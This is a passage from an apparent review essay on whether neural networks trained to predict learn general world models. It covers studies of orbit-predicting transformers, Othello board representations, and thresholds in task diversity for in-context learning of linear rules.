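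The same caution applies to the best-known negative result. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. When they searched for a formula that fitted its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, all wrong. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and didn't involve distance.

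At least part of this failure should not count against the theory, because no agent could have learned the planets' masses from their orbits. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, and the sun's gravity accelerates light and heavy planets equally. A planet of twice the mass would therefore follow practically the same orbit but feel twice the force. The training task does distinguish between different positions and velocities, since these determine where a planet goes next. A good predictor must have that information, but not necessarily in a form that would let it infer Newton's law from a few examples of forces.

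Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to discover which bins were neighbours. A linear probe of the resulting codes recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see:

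| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given only a short stretch of the orbit represented forces, as Newton did, while the one given a longer stretch represented the whole ellipse, as Kepler did, and predicted more accurately. Both networks predicted orbits, so the task did not determine which form a network used. In these simulations the force depends only on the planet's current position, which is part of the input, so both networks had the information needed to compute it. The high score for forces shows only that the first network had computed them in a form that a linear probe could read.

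Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test. They train copies of a network on small datasets in which each state of the world has a random label, 0 or 1. A network that relies on the true state should predict the same label for two inputs that lead to the same state, and be able to predict different labels for two inputs that don't. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves made the network worse at telling boards apart.

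The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to draw the board, the networks often drew a wrong one that allowed the same legal next moves as the true board. This is close to what overlaying the best actions would predict. A transformer can look back over the whole game before every prediction, so it doesn't need to tell such boards apart to name a legal next move.

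Some of the networks, however, were recurrent and had to carry their memory forward. Two boards that allow the same moves now usually allow different ones later, so the tasks do distinguish such boards for these networks. Confusing the boards would count against the theory if the networks had played almost perfectly and their memories had not kept the difference between them. But their first choice of move was legal only about 90% of the time, and the test examined their answers after retraining, not their memories. The near-perfect probe for "mine" and "theirs" shows that a network of this kind can represent the board even if a new task doesn't use it.

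### Thresholds in the number of training tasks

Much of the recent interest in task diversity goes back to *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós and colleagues, 2023). They trained transformers to infer a hidden linear rule from a series of examples and apply it to a new input. Researchers in this area call each rule a "task". In the terms used so far, the rule is a hidden state, and the network's task is always to predict the next value.

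Raventós and colleagues varied the number of rules in training while keeping the total number of sequences the same. With up to about 64 rules, the network's errors on those rules closely matched those of an ideal reasoner who knew that the answer had to be one of them. The network was nearly optimal for its training but couldn't handle a new rule. When trained on many more rules, it began to solve new ones. In a smaller version of the network, this change came at about 2^11.5 (2,900) rules. Beyond that number, the network learned much as it would have with an unlimited supply of rules.

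This result counts against the idea that optimal performance will force an agent to be general. With any finite list of rules, an optimal agent needs only the posterior over that list. The networks that could handle new rules were the ones that fell short of the optimum for their training. Their generality came from limits on learning, so the threshold does not measure how many tasks would force an optimal agent to keep a full model.

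Later work supports this reading. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues found the same shift from memorizing to generalizing in several settings, including drawing balls from urns (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) separates two thresholds in the number of rules. Above the first, the network learns the general method before it can memorize the rules, because memorizing takes longer with more rules, while the general method takes about as long to learn however many there are. Above the second, the network probably lacks the capacity to store and retrieve all the rules, even with more training.

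*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the change in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. As training reduces the error on the training data, the error on new data rises if there are few rules and falls if there are many. When the rules have more dimensions, the network needs more of them to generalize equally well.

The spread of the training rules matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both. Networks trained on many rules from a narrow range could solve new rules from that range but not from outside it. Networks generalized beyond their training range only when the angle that measured the spread passed about 120°, and this threshold hardly changed with the number of dimensions or the depth of the network.
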